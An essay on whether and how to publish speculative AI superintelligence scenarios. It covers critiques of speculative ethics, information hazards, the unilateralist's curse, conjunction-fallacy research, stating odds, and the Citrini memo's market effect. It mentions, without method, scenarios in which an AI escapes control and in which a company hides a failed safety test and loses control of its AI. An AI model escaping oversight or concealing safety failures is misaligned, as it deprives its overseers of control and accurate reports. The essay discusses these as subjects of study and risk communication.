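Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, made the best-known argument against this kind of speculation in *If and Then* (2007), before most people had heard of superintelligence. He was writing about ethicists who debated immortality and mind-reading machines on the basis of early nanotechnology. They began with a technology that might be possible and concluded that one of its consequences needed attention now, as if the technology were inevitable.

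He gives the example of research on ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. But this conditional claim easily turns into an accusation that anyone who doubts that research can soon deliver immortality is complicit in murder.

Nordmann has three objections to such reasoning. First, it relies on credulity, since a prediction starts to seem respectable merely because people are making it. Second, it wastes ethical concern, which he considers scarce, on "incredible futures" while present technologies go unexamined. Third, we cannot sensibly judge a future in which human beings and their values have changed, because we have no fixed standard to judge it by. He wants us to ask why we should accept a particular promise about technology now.

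Nordmann is particularly good on trends. In 2002, paralysed patients using a brain implant could transmit 2 bits of information a minute to a computer, and by 2006 they could transmit 40. A workshop's draft minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at nearly the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that spelling out words by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. Similarly, someone whose superintelligence scenario starts from AI systems' growing skill at programming needs a reason to think that this skill leads to superintelligence.

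Nordmann contrasts speculative scenarios with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He accuses the philosopher Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof by writing that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a "big assumption" that could well be false. Nordmann thinks Bostrom infers from our uncertainty that both outcomes are equally likely. That reading is uncharitable, because someone can refuse to rule out an outcome and still think it improbable. But Nordmann is right that an author who wants people to act should give them positive evidence, and that "you can't prove it won't happen" provides none.

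### The critique applied to AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's argument to AI in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk. They found that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, infrastructure and politics. Many instead calculated probabilities or dates, which in the reviewers' view made speculation seem precise and turned authors into "experts". They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise.

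Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, about six months before AI 2027 appeared, and did not review published scenarios. Part of their complaint applies poorly to such scenarios. Rivalry with China drives the plot of AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project suggests testing a plan by asking what happens if China has time to build its own supply chain for computing power. If anything, the complaint is a reason to prefer detailed scenarios, because someone who narrates events month by month has to say where the chips come from. Bareis and colleagues grant that speculation helps people break out of habits of thought. They object more to its immediate influence on policy, and a vivid scenario can have more such influence than a journal article.

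In *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) also worry about attention. They accept that superintelligence is possible but think its charisma distorts our judgement of it. They extend the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma from people to events, and their main example is Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. Following the psychologist Elke Weber, they say that people have a "finite pool of worry". We may therefore worry too much about a machine uprising and too little about climate change, which lacks Skynet's charisma. A good storyteller might make this worse, even if she labels her story accurately.

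Nanotechnology offers a precedent. In 1986 Eric Drexler described how self-replicating machines might turn the world into "grey goo". *Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, recounts how this scenario came to dominate public ideas of the field, although the research mostly produced tiny particles for materials such as textiles and cosmetics. By 2004 Drexler regretted the phrase and complained that fear of the scenario was interfering with research. He also acknowledged that nanoscale manufacturing did not require self-replicating machines. King and colleagues think the scenario probably took up attention that ethicists could have given to whether nanomaterials are toxic. Nobody can measure how much attention was lost, but Drexler's regret is a reason to take the harm seriously.

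### Replies to the critics

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann. As King and colleagues reconstruct her argument, some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very good, and we ought to find out which so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones. This takes ethical analysis, so we ought to consider the ethics of future possibilities. If ethicists wait until a problem arises, they can only help to clean up afterwards.

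King and colleagues accept that some remote possibilities deserve attention, but say that Roache gives no way of choosing them. They argue that finding the important ones would require us to imagine and assess every possible future. This asks too much of Roache. A doctor orders tests after roughly judging which diseases would be serious and which the symptoms make likely enough to check, without considering every conceivable disease. Ethicists can sort futures in the same way, although they will disagree about likelihood much more than doctors do.

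King and colleagues' own survey includes a case that supports Roache. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led America's genome research institute, imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 receiving preventive drugs chosen to suit his genes. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010, but the Human Genome Project had spent 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues credit this work with producing timely guidelines and laws. The preparation was useful even though the scenario's date was wrong. However, it addressed a modest extension of existing medicine, and superintelligence is much further from anything we know.

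The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is about how far ahead we can usefully look. He describes a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI and society. He thinks ethicists should make conditional projections within this horizon by assuming a plausible extension of today's systems, placing it in today's institutions, and looking for particular hazards and opportunities without trying to predict how everything will turn out.

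He thinks this work is most worthwhile when technology is advancing quickly, new research can reach the public soon, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can influence them. In his view, AI meets these conditions better than nanotechnology did, partly because ethicists can influence how the systems are designed. He gives the example of biased algorithms, where researchers' early warnings led to fixes, and so to less discrimination than people who read the warnings might have feared.

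Lazar thinks that looking beyond the horizon is probably a bad strategy. He suspects that AI capable of transforming every part of society lies within the horizon, since it may well resemble current systems and come from the same companies, but he accepts that reasonable experts disagree. A scenario can also cross the horizon partway through. In AI 2027, a company uses AI to speed up its own research, which recognisably extends present practice, but the world of 2030 under superintelligence is much harder to reason about. An author might therefore describe the early part in detail and only outline the late part. An opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School similarly recommends that, in ethics generally, the more someone has to speculate about a technology's features, the less she should try to draw practical recommendations from it.

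Lazar's answer to the charge of spreading hype is weaker. He says that conditional projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype", but they can if readers drop the condition, a common misreading of scenarios that Nordmann describes. Lazar is more convincing about attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that whether concern about one problem takes attention from another is an empirical question. Neither Nordmann's metaphor of a scarce resource nor Agar and Vilaça's finite pool answers it for a particular scenario.

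### Information hazards

Critics of speculation fear that a scenario will be empty or distracting, but it can also be dangerous because parts of it are accurate. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguishes many types, but only a few matter much for scenarios. *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, restates his definitions of three of them.

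A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Few scenarios contain anything comparable, though an author who wants her plot to be realistic might name a real weakness in a data centre's security. The remedy is to cut that detail. She can write that an AI system escaped without explaining how to help one escape, and readers can still follow the politics afterwards.

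An idea hazard is a risk created by a general idea, even without details. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a post titled *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Such a post may alert employees and directors who could prevent a takeover, but it may also give a chief executive the idea. Cutting details from such a text does not remove the hazard, because the idea is its whole point.

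If the chief executive had already thought of the idea, the risk would be an attention hazard, where pointing to an idea increases the danger even though people already know about it. Scenarios are unusually likely to have this effect because they make familiar ideas memorable, so "it's already public" is a weaker defence than it sounds. The Alignment Forum entry also titled *Information Hazards* gives Bostrom's longer list, which includes a "psychological reaction hazard". This describes the harm when an accurate account leaves a reader in despair.

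The definition covers only true information, so it leaves out many of the harms a scenario can cause. For example, a reader who panics because she mistakes an invented bank failure for a real one is reacting to a falsehood. A scenario mixes facts about current AI with guesses about the future, and a publisher has to consider the harm that each could do. The publisher may also need to consider how the text could affect AI systems, since developers may train future models on it.

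### When several groups have the same idea

Suppose that five groups independently think of the same harmful scenario, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe and publishing it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 67 per cent. With ten groups it would be about 89 per cent. The scenario will probably be published even though each group is fairly careful, because the most optimistic group in effect makes the decision. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

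Consultation changes the chance of publication by changing who decides. The table shows this chance under different rules, assuming the groups also have a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a safe text as harmful.

| Rule | A harmful text comes out | A safe text comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may publish | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three of the five must approve | 6% | 94% |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 33% |

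A majority vote does well at both blocking harmful texts and letting safe ones through. Giving every group a veto prevents almost all harmful publications, but it also suppresses a safe text two times out of three. PauseAI fears a similar suppression when it tells supporters not to censor themselves.

Even without a vote, a group can learn something from the others' silence. Suppose it starts with even odds that the text is safe, judges it safe, and then learns that the other four judged it harmful. If all five judge independently and are each right 80% of the time, the odds are now 64 to 1 that the text is harmful. But the group has to know why the others held back. If they feared for their reputations or never thought of the idea, their silence is only weak evidence of danger.

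The calculation also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, but people who write about superintelligence often read the same blogs and know each other. If all five groups shared every blind spot, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a harmful text being published would be 20 per cent under every rule in the table. That is lower than the 67 per cent calculated for the rule that anyone may publish, but much higher than the 6 per cent calculated for a majority vote. An author who consults four friends with the same training may become more confident without making publication much safer. She would do better to ask a security specialist, a mental health professional, or someone who thinks the whole subject is nonsense.

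Deciding independently also causes problems after one group publishes, because the others may conclude that the harm is done and release their own versions, perhaps with more detail. An agreement to consult therefore needs to cover what the others will do if one group breaks it.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko speculated on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. It might do this because the threat of punishment would give people a reason to help now. Someone who had never heard the idea would have nothing to fear, so reading the post seemed to put the reader at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted it and banned discussion of the idea for several years.

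The ban helped make the idea famous as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills with a glance. Other websites discussed it, often focusing on the ban, and journalists later did the same. Yudkowsky later said that he had not thought the argument worked, but objected to someone posting an idea that the poster believed could harm readers. To outsiders, the deletion looked like evidence that an expert took the threat seriously.

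The case shows that suppression can spread an idea, but we can't tell from it how often this happens. We hear about the attempts that failed, but not about the scenarios that authors chose not to publish. Yudkowsky was also trying to remove something people had already read, which is much harder than not publishing it, and a public ban on an open forum is conspicuous.

One argument against some kinds of limited release is that a scenario marked as too dangerous for the public may attract more interest if it leaks than it would have on an ordinary website. EAF's guidelines for writers contained nothing sensational, but their private circulation still became a large part of the complaint against them. Anyone who restricts a text should have a plain explanation ready to publish and should avoid boasting about how dangerous the text is.

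### Questions to answer before release

Publishers should write down their answers before release, while they can still change their minds. A written record also makes it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen a problem.

1. What does the story show that a list of assumptions and conclusions would not? If the answer is "nothing", publish the list.
2. Who needs to read it, and could they act on a private copy?
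3. What is the evidence for the first "if"? Does the trend behind it really lead to the capability in the story?
4. At what point does the story go beyond what anyone can infer from present AI and present institutions, and does any recommendation depend on what happens after that point?
5. Which details could help someone to cause harm, and does the plot still work without them?
6. Which outsiders have read the draft, what did they advise, and in what ways do they think differently from the authors?
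7. Has another group held back something similar, and why?
8. Who gains money or influence if readers worry about this future? Does that include the authors?
9. How might the text affect governments, frightened readers and AI systems trained on it?
10. If the text leaks or someone garbles it, who will respond, and how quickly?
11. What would a reviewer have to say to stop publication? If no answer could stop it, the authors have already decided, and the review is a formality.

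## Saying how likely the story is

An author who publishes a scenario has to tell readers how likely the story is. This is hard because each added detail makes the story less likely but can make it more convincing.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 85 per cent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened. A reader who examines the steps one at a time will probably accept every one. But the chance of the whole story coming true is all ten probabilities multiplied together, 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. With twenty such steps, it would be about 4 per cent. For a ten-step story to have even odds, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely.

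The steps do not have to be independent, since each figure of 85 per cent is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. It is more useful to state the chance that the few events on which the argument depends will all happen than the chance of the whole scenario. A long scenario has far more than ten steps if we count every spy, vote and product launch, so the chance that all of it happens exactly as written is practically zero, and no author expects it to.

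Critics can misuse the same arithmetic. A story in which a company loses control of its AI in 2029 might have a 5 per cent chance of coming true, but the chance that the company loses control in one way or another might be 30 per cent. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of ten steps and calls the ending improbable has shown only that one route to it is improbable. Critics may also set the probabilities of later steps too low by forgetting what the story has already assumed. If AI systems have taken over AI research by step six, some of the usual reasons for doubting step seven no longer apply.

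### Why detail persuades

Under the conjunction rule, two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break this rule. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people judged Linda more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers told people only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

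In April 1982 they also asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to judge the chances of various events in 1983. Half the students considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and gave it an average chance of 2.2 per cent. The others considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and gave it an average of 3.1 per cent, although an earthquake there is only one way the flood could happen.

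Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982 the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average probability of 0.14 per cent to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The forecasters also thought a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption less likely (0.22 per cent) than the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36 per cent).

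Tversky and Kahneman think the causal link misleads people. An invasion of Poland would be a good reason to break off relations, so people naturally consider how likely the break would be if the invasion happened. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for the two events together. A simpler question supports this explanation. The researchers asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Scenario writers supply causes throughout, because a plot depends on them.

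The forecasters' answers can be defended. Each forecaster in Istanbul gave only one of the two estimates, and those who read about Poland had learned of a way a diplomatic break could happen that the others might not have considered. It can be reasonable to raise an estimate after learning this. But this defence does not excuse the students who compared both statements about the heart attack and chose the narrower one. It also does not help the scenario's author much, because her readers may still give the whole story better odds than other people give to its outcome alone. The defence does limit what we can infer about how often people reason badly, and the researchers say they designed their problems to bring out the error.

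Merely imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game but did not change their predictions of its record, so imagining an event does not reliably affect every related prediction.

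Carroll also asked some students to explain how the imagined event could have come about. Their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. This suggests that a scenario can affect a reader's expectations even if its reasoning doesn't persuade her. A footnote admitting a weak link in the argument may therefore do little to reduce the scene's influence.

### Scenarios and the people who write them

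Authors spend longer picturing their scenarios than anyone else does, which may make the scenarios seem more likely to them, and specialists are susceptible to this too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over almost twenty years. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up. When the experts answered that simple question, their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. They then gave probabilities to many more specific futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

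Tetlock called experts who draw on many different ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs". Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 2.09. According to Collins, even when the foxes scaled their figures back to total one, their accuracy had dropped to the hedgehogs' level. *Mind Wide Open*, an essay by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, describes the same pattern in exercises about Canada and the Japanese economy. The experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. Caplan quotes Tetlock's explanation that once the images are vivid "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

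This is awkward for scenario writing, because we would normally want an open-minded specialist to write the scenario. She can still write one, but she should write down her odds for the main outcomes before she drafts the plot, while she is considering only the simple question. If the odds have risen by the time she finishes, she can ask whether she found a new reason or whether months of picturing one future made it seem more likely. Correcting the odds afterwards may be too late, since the foxes' rescaled forecasts were still worse than their original ones.

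Stating odds as counts can also help readers. In another version of the heart attack question, Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages, and 65 per cent gave the narrower group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, the error rate was 25 per cent, and 11 per cent among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The error became less common but persisted, so the result only partly supports the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's broader claim, described by Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. The benefit may be smaller for scenarios about superintelligence, which are much harder to judge than a health survey, but an author loses nothing by writing "in about 5 of 100 futures" and printing the odds of the outcome next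 to the lower odds of the story that leads to it.

### The most likely year and the even-odds date

Dates cause a separate problem. Suppose a forecaster gives the following chances for the year in which AI systems will first do all AI research without human help.

| Period | Chance that it happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% |
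| 2029 | 12% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | – |

She gives no single year after 2030 more than 18 per cent. Her modal year, the most likely one on the list, is therefore 2027. Her median date is in 2030, when the running total passes 50 per cent. If she thinks the event is equally likely in every month of 2030, the median is about the middle of that year. Both figures correctly summarise the same beliefs, but anyone who hears only "2027" will badly misjudge what she thinks, because she gives an 82 per cent chance that the event won't happen that year.

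For a technology that might come soon, the modal (most likely) year is often earlier than the median. The technology cannot arrive in the past, but it could arrive decades later or never, and those possibilities push the median later without changing the most likely year. A forecaster who thought there was a 60 per cent chance that it would never arrive could still give a modal year, but would have no median date.

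Confusing the two figures also distorts reports of how far a forecast has changed. Suppose that the forecaster lowers 2028 to 13 per cent, 2029 to 10 per cent and 2030 to 8 per cent, and moves those six points to later years. The chance by the end of 2030 is now 49 per cent, so her median moves from the middle of 2030 to early 2031. Her modal year is still 2027. A journalist who compares the old modal year with the new median will report that her forecast is four years later, when her median has moved by less than one. The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers made this sort of comparison in reporting its later forecasts.

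Readers can confuse these with a third date, which comes from setting every uncertain input in a computer model to its median value and running the model once. The AI Futures Project notes that this date can differ significantly from the median of many runs with randomly varied inputs. It also distinguishes both from an "all-things-considered" forecast, in which the forecaster adjusts the model's result for whatever she thinks it leaves out. An author who prints a date should say which of these it is.

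### Why AI 2027 kept its year

AI 2027 illustrates the gap between the modal year and the median. When its authors began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was in 2027, according to the AI Futures Project. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2031. So at publication, neither gave AGI even odds of arriving by the end of 2027, and they have since revised their dates again.

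Lifland's figure also shows that a forecaster's view can differ by years from his own model's results. Two versions of the group's model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI system better than the best human programmers. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or leave something out, and because other approaches pointed to later dates. He then added a year for the step from superhuman coder to AGI.

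On the day the scenario appeared, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the date stayed 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "it would be annoying to change". He subtitled the post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The argument for setting the story in the modal year is stronger than critics might think. A story has to happen in some year, and moving it to the median would not make it more likely to be right. In the invented table above, the modal year, 2027, has an 18 per cent chance, while the median year, 2030, has 10 per cent. An early date also gives officials a difficult case that they might otherwise ignore and would have less time to prepare for.

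The inconvenience is a weaker reason, though it has some merit. In a month-by-month plot, a delay of a year or more would affect the supply of chips, the state of the Chinese programme and the politics in Washington, so the authors would have had to rework much of the story. But many more people would see the title than read the text, and the authors knew before publication that their medians were later, so they could have foreseen the misreading. The AI Futures Project accepts that it did not report its old medians very prominently.

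*AI 2027* could have kept its plot in 2027 and still avoided most of the misreading by changing its title or putting the odds directly underneath. Alexander's description of an "80th percentile fast scenario" could have become a decent subtitle, such as "A future faster than four out of five we considered". Readers would then have known how fast the scenario was, but not whether the race or the slowdown was the more likely ending. An author needs to give separate odds for the date and the plot, because a reader can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

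### Odds at each branch

Authors can say how likely a story is in several ways. One is to write a single story and give a probability at each point where the plot could fork. For example, an author might give a 40 per cent chance that companies automate AI research by 2030. If they do, she gives a 30 per cent chance that the government takes control of the leading company, and if that happens, a 50 per cent chance of a treaty with China. The story that ends with the treaty then has a 6 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5).

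The author can check her estimate by listing the other endings and making sure that all the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. She gives a 60 per cent chance that companies do not automate AI research by 2030, a 28 per cent chance that they do and the government leaves them alone, a 6 per cent chance that they do and the government takes control without a treaty, and a 6 per cent chance that there is a treaty. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to 158 per cent, which they would have avoided by making this check as they went along.

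A reader who follows only the treaty branch will see probabilities of 40, 30 and 50 per cent, and may remember only the last. He may then tell a colleague that the author gives a treaty a 50 per cent chance, when the three multiplied together give only 6 per cent. The author should print the overall probability of each ending at the ending itself. She should also limit herself to a few forks, both for the sake of the prose and because she is unlikely to have a considered opinion about every event in the book.

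### Several scenarios and no odds

The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations instead published several scenarios without saying how likely they were. One argument for publishing several is that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it, as Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns. Readers can also tell that the scenarios are not all predictions, since they cannot all happen.

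The Centre for Future Generations has explained its method in unusual detail. Its staff began with 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI, cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI agents could make the whole AI research process at least three times faster. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, would sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful systems.

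Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The staff threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. They then wrote year-by-year drafts and revised them over several months with comments from 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The staff had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts suggested a long standoff instead, so the staff wrote both endings.

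The Centre for Future Generations considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there without being distracted by which was more probable. This is reasonable if an official is testing whether a plan would survive an arms race. But she also has to decide how much money to spend preparing for an arms race and how much to spend preparing for a slump in AI investment, and scenarios without likelihoods do not help her with that.

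The method also relied on judgements of probability that readers never see, because the staff had to decide which combinations were implausible before discarding them. For example, they left out an arms race in which AI had not automated AI research, because they thought governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without that automation. They also left out a world with powerful, freely downloadable AI models and no large-scale misuse, but they say they did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such a world is unlikely.

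A reader who estimates the odds by counting scenarios will get a bad answer. If four out of five scenarios in a collection end in disaster, she might conclude that disaster has an 80 per cent chance, when the authors included so many disasters only because they thought them worth preparing for. Authors who do not want to give odds should at least say why they chose their scenarios, which futures they left out, and that the number of bad endings is not evidence of how likely a bad ending is.

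### The climate precedent

Climate researchers have already debated whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to give any of them a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), a commentary in *Nature*. The IPCC's projections for warming by 2100 ran from 1.4 to 5.8 °C, and someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know how likely the top of that range is. Schneider argued that if the experts did not estimate the odds, users with less knowledge would make up their own.

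Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They said that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can rerun the century to see how often people burn more coal, and emissions also depend on what people choose to do. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that invented expert probabilities would hide real uncertainty.

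Their point about choice is the stronger one, and it applies to superintelligence. If a minister reads that there is a 70 per cent chance of no treaty on AI, she may treat her own decision as something outside her control. An author can largely avoid this by giving odds that depend on a stated condition, such as governments keeping their present policies. The point about frequencies is less convincing. Forecasters regularly give odds on elections that will happen only once, and Tversky and Kahneman observe that people who know different things can properly give different probabilities to the same event. An author can explain that her number expresses her own belief.

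Later events mostly support Schneider. In the following decade, climate modellers began to use four new pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations, the highest called RCP8.5. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters described how it was used in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), also in Nature. Its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future in which coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100. Yet many researchers, officials and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it showed what would happen without new climate policies. Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies would lead to about 3 °C of warming, while RCP8.5 implied nearly 5 °C. They asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

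The lack of odds was probably not the only cause. Modellers used RCP8.5 in a lot of published research because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. But the label "business as usual" implied that the scenario was likely, although it had no stated probability, and people who studied crops or flooding had little reason to check. A superintelligence scenario could be misread in the same way if analysts chose the fastest one because it produced the most striking results, and officials then took those results as what to expect if they did nothing.

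### A forecast beside the story

A third approach is to leave the story unchanged and publish a short forecast with it. This would combine the work of scenario planners and forecasters, who have often disagreed. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that scenario planners think there are so many possible futures that we can judge only whether one is plausible, while forecasters think they can calculate odds. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining plausible scenarios with estimates of how likely each one is. *Integrated strategic forecasting*, an online summary of work by the research organisation RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus, suggests pairing scenarios with forecasts from a crowd, because policymakers cannot learn from scenarios alone which futures are more likely.

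The nine questions from the Centre for Future Generations would suit this approach well. Several are defined precisely enough for forecasters to answer and for someone to check the answers later. If a crowd of forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance that AI agents would triple the speed of AI research by 2030, any scenario in which that happened could be at most 30 per cent likely, however convincing its plot. The publisher could update that number each year without changing the story.

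When a story is also meant as a forecast, stating its odds separately seems the best of the remedies. The prose stays readable, and authors who disagree can give different odds for the same plot. But people can pass on the story without the forecast, as happened with AI 2027, which explained its dates largely in supplements. The main figures should therefore be on the same page as the title, in words that a hurried reporter can copy.

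The words themselves need some care. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post about its changing forecasts recommended using a fixed scale of probability words, so that a term such as "likely" always stands for the same range. Numbers are safer still. The forecaster in the table might put the following statement under her title, written here for an imaginary scenario in which a company automates AI research in 2027, hides a failed safety test and loses control of its AI:

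> **How likely is this?** We do not expect this story to happen as written, and we invented the names, conversations and exact months. We set the story in 2027 because we think that is the most likely year for AI systems to do all the work of AI research, but we give that year only an 18 per cent chance. We think there is an even chance that it happens by the middle of 2030, and a 45 per cent chance that it happens after 2030 or never. One of us disagrees, and thinks there is an even chance by 2034. We expect about 4 in 100 futures to follow our main plot, in which a company automates its research in 2027, hides a failed safety test and then loses control of its AI. We expect people to lose control of AI by 2040 in about 15 of the 100, mostly in other ways. These figures assume that governments pass no major new limits on AI. They are our personal judgements as of 1 December 2026, and we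 wrote them down before we drafted the plot.

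## Whether readers heed the label "not a prediction"

Most scenarios come with a disclaimer of a few words rather than the paragraph needed to state the odds in full. The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios "not predictions", and Citrini Research used almost the same phrase in its memo about an economic collapse caused by AI. The memo is a useful test of such labels because many of its readers were investors, and share prices moved the next day.

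### The memo and the days after it

Citrini published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on the newsletter platform Substack on 22 February 2026. The label is in bold in the second paragraph of a short preface. Below the preface, the authors crossed out the real date and replaced it with 30 June 2028.

In the story, companies replace office workers with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and spend the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, so profits come under pressure and companies cut more jobs. Citrini tied many of the steps to real businesses. DoorDash, a food delivery company, loses its customers to AI agents that compare twenty rival apps. Shares in ServiceNow, a software company, fall 18 per cent in October 2026, and Mastercard's fall 9 per cent in April 2027 as agents look for ways to avoid card fees. Citrini announced both companies' results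 in capital-letter headlines credited to Bloomberg, a real news agency. The story ends by returning to February 2026, where Citrini says it is certain that some of this will not happen.

On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell 821.9 points, or 1.7 per cent, and the S&P 500 fell about 1 per cent, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Shares in DoorDash, American Express, ServiceNow and Mastercard, all named in the memo, fell between 4 and 8 per cent, according to Diario Financiero's *La pequeña empresa que puso a temblar al mercado*. Software and technology shares lost more than $200 billion in value. Literary Hub's *This week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story* attributes the whole loss to the memo in its headline, but its text says the memo was probably not the only cause.

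The shares rose again with the wider market on Tuesday. In an interview that other outlets credit to Bloomberg, the memo's co-author James van Geelen said he had not expected the market reaction. According to NDTV Profit's *Citrini Founder Shocked His AI Prediction Spurred Stocks Selloff*, he would have charged for the memo if he had thought it would move share prices. He did not say that he should have left it unwritten or labelled it differently.

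Citrini charges $128 a month for its special reports, according to Diario Financiero. If it had charged for the memo too, fewer people would have misread it, but subscribers could have sold before everyone else.

Van Geelen also said that Citrini had no short positions (bets on falling share prices) in the companies that fell. An author who names listed companies should put such a statement in the preface, where investors can see it before they trade. Still, the memo brought Citrini business, as potential customers asked for its research that Monday. In April, Citrini joked that its hypothetical scenarios had also led to death threats, though "only *semi*-credible ones".

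### The economists' replies

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the best-known rebuttal, a report by Frank Flight of Citadel Securities. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year. He argued that companies usually adopt new technology slowly at first, and that a rush to automate would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. He also thought the memo was wrong about spending, because if AI makes goods cheaper, people who still have jobs can buy more, and the owners of AI companies will spend, invest or pay tax on their profits.

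Krugman made a similar argument about spending and could not think of a case in which technological disruption had itself caused an economic crisis. He allowed that if the people and firms who lost out were deep in debt, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but Citrini had built its story around debt, including the $13 trillion Americans owe on their homes. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much debt the losers would have.

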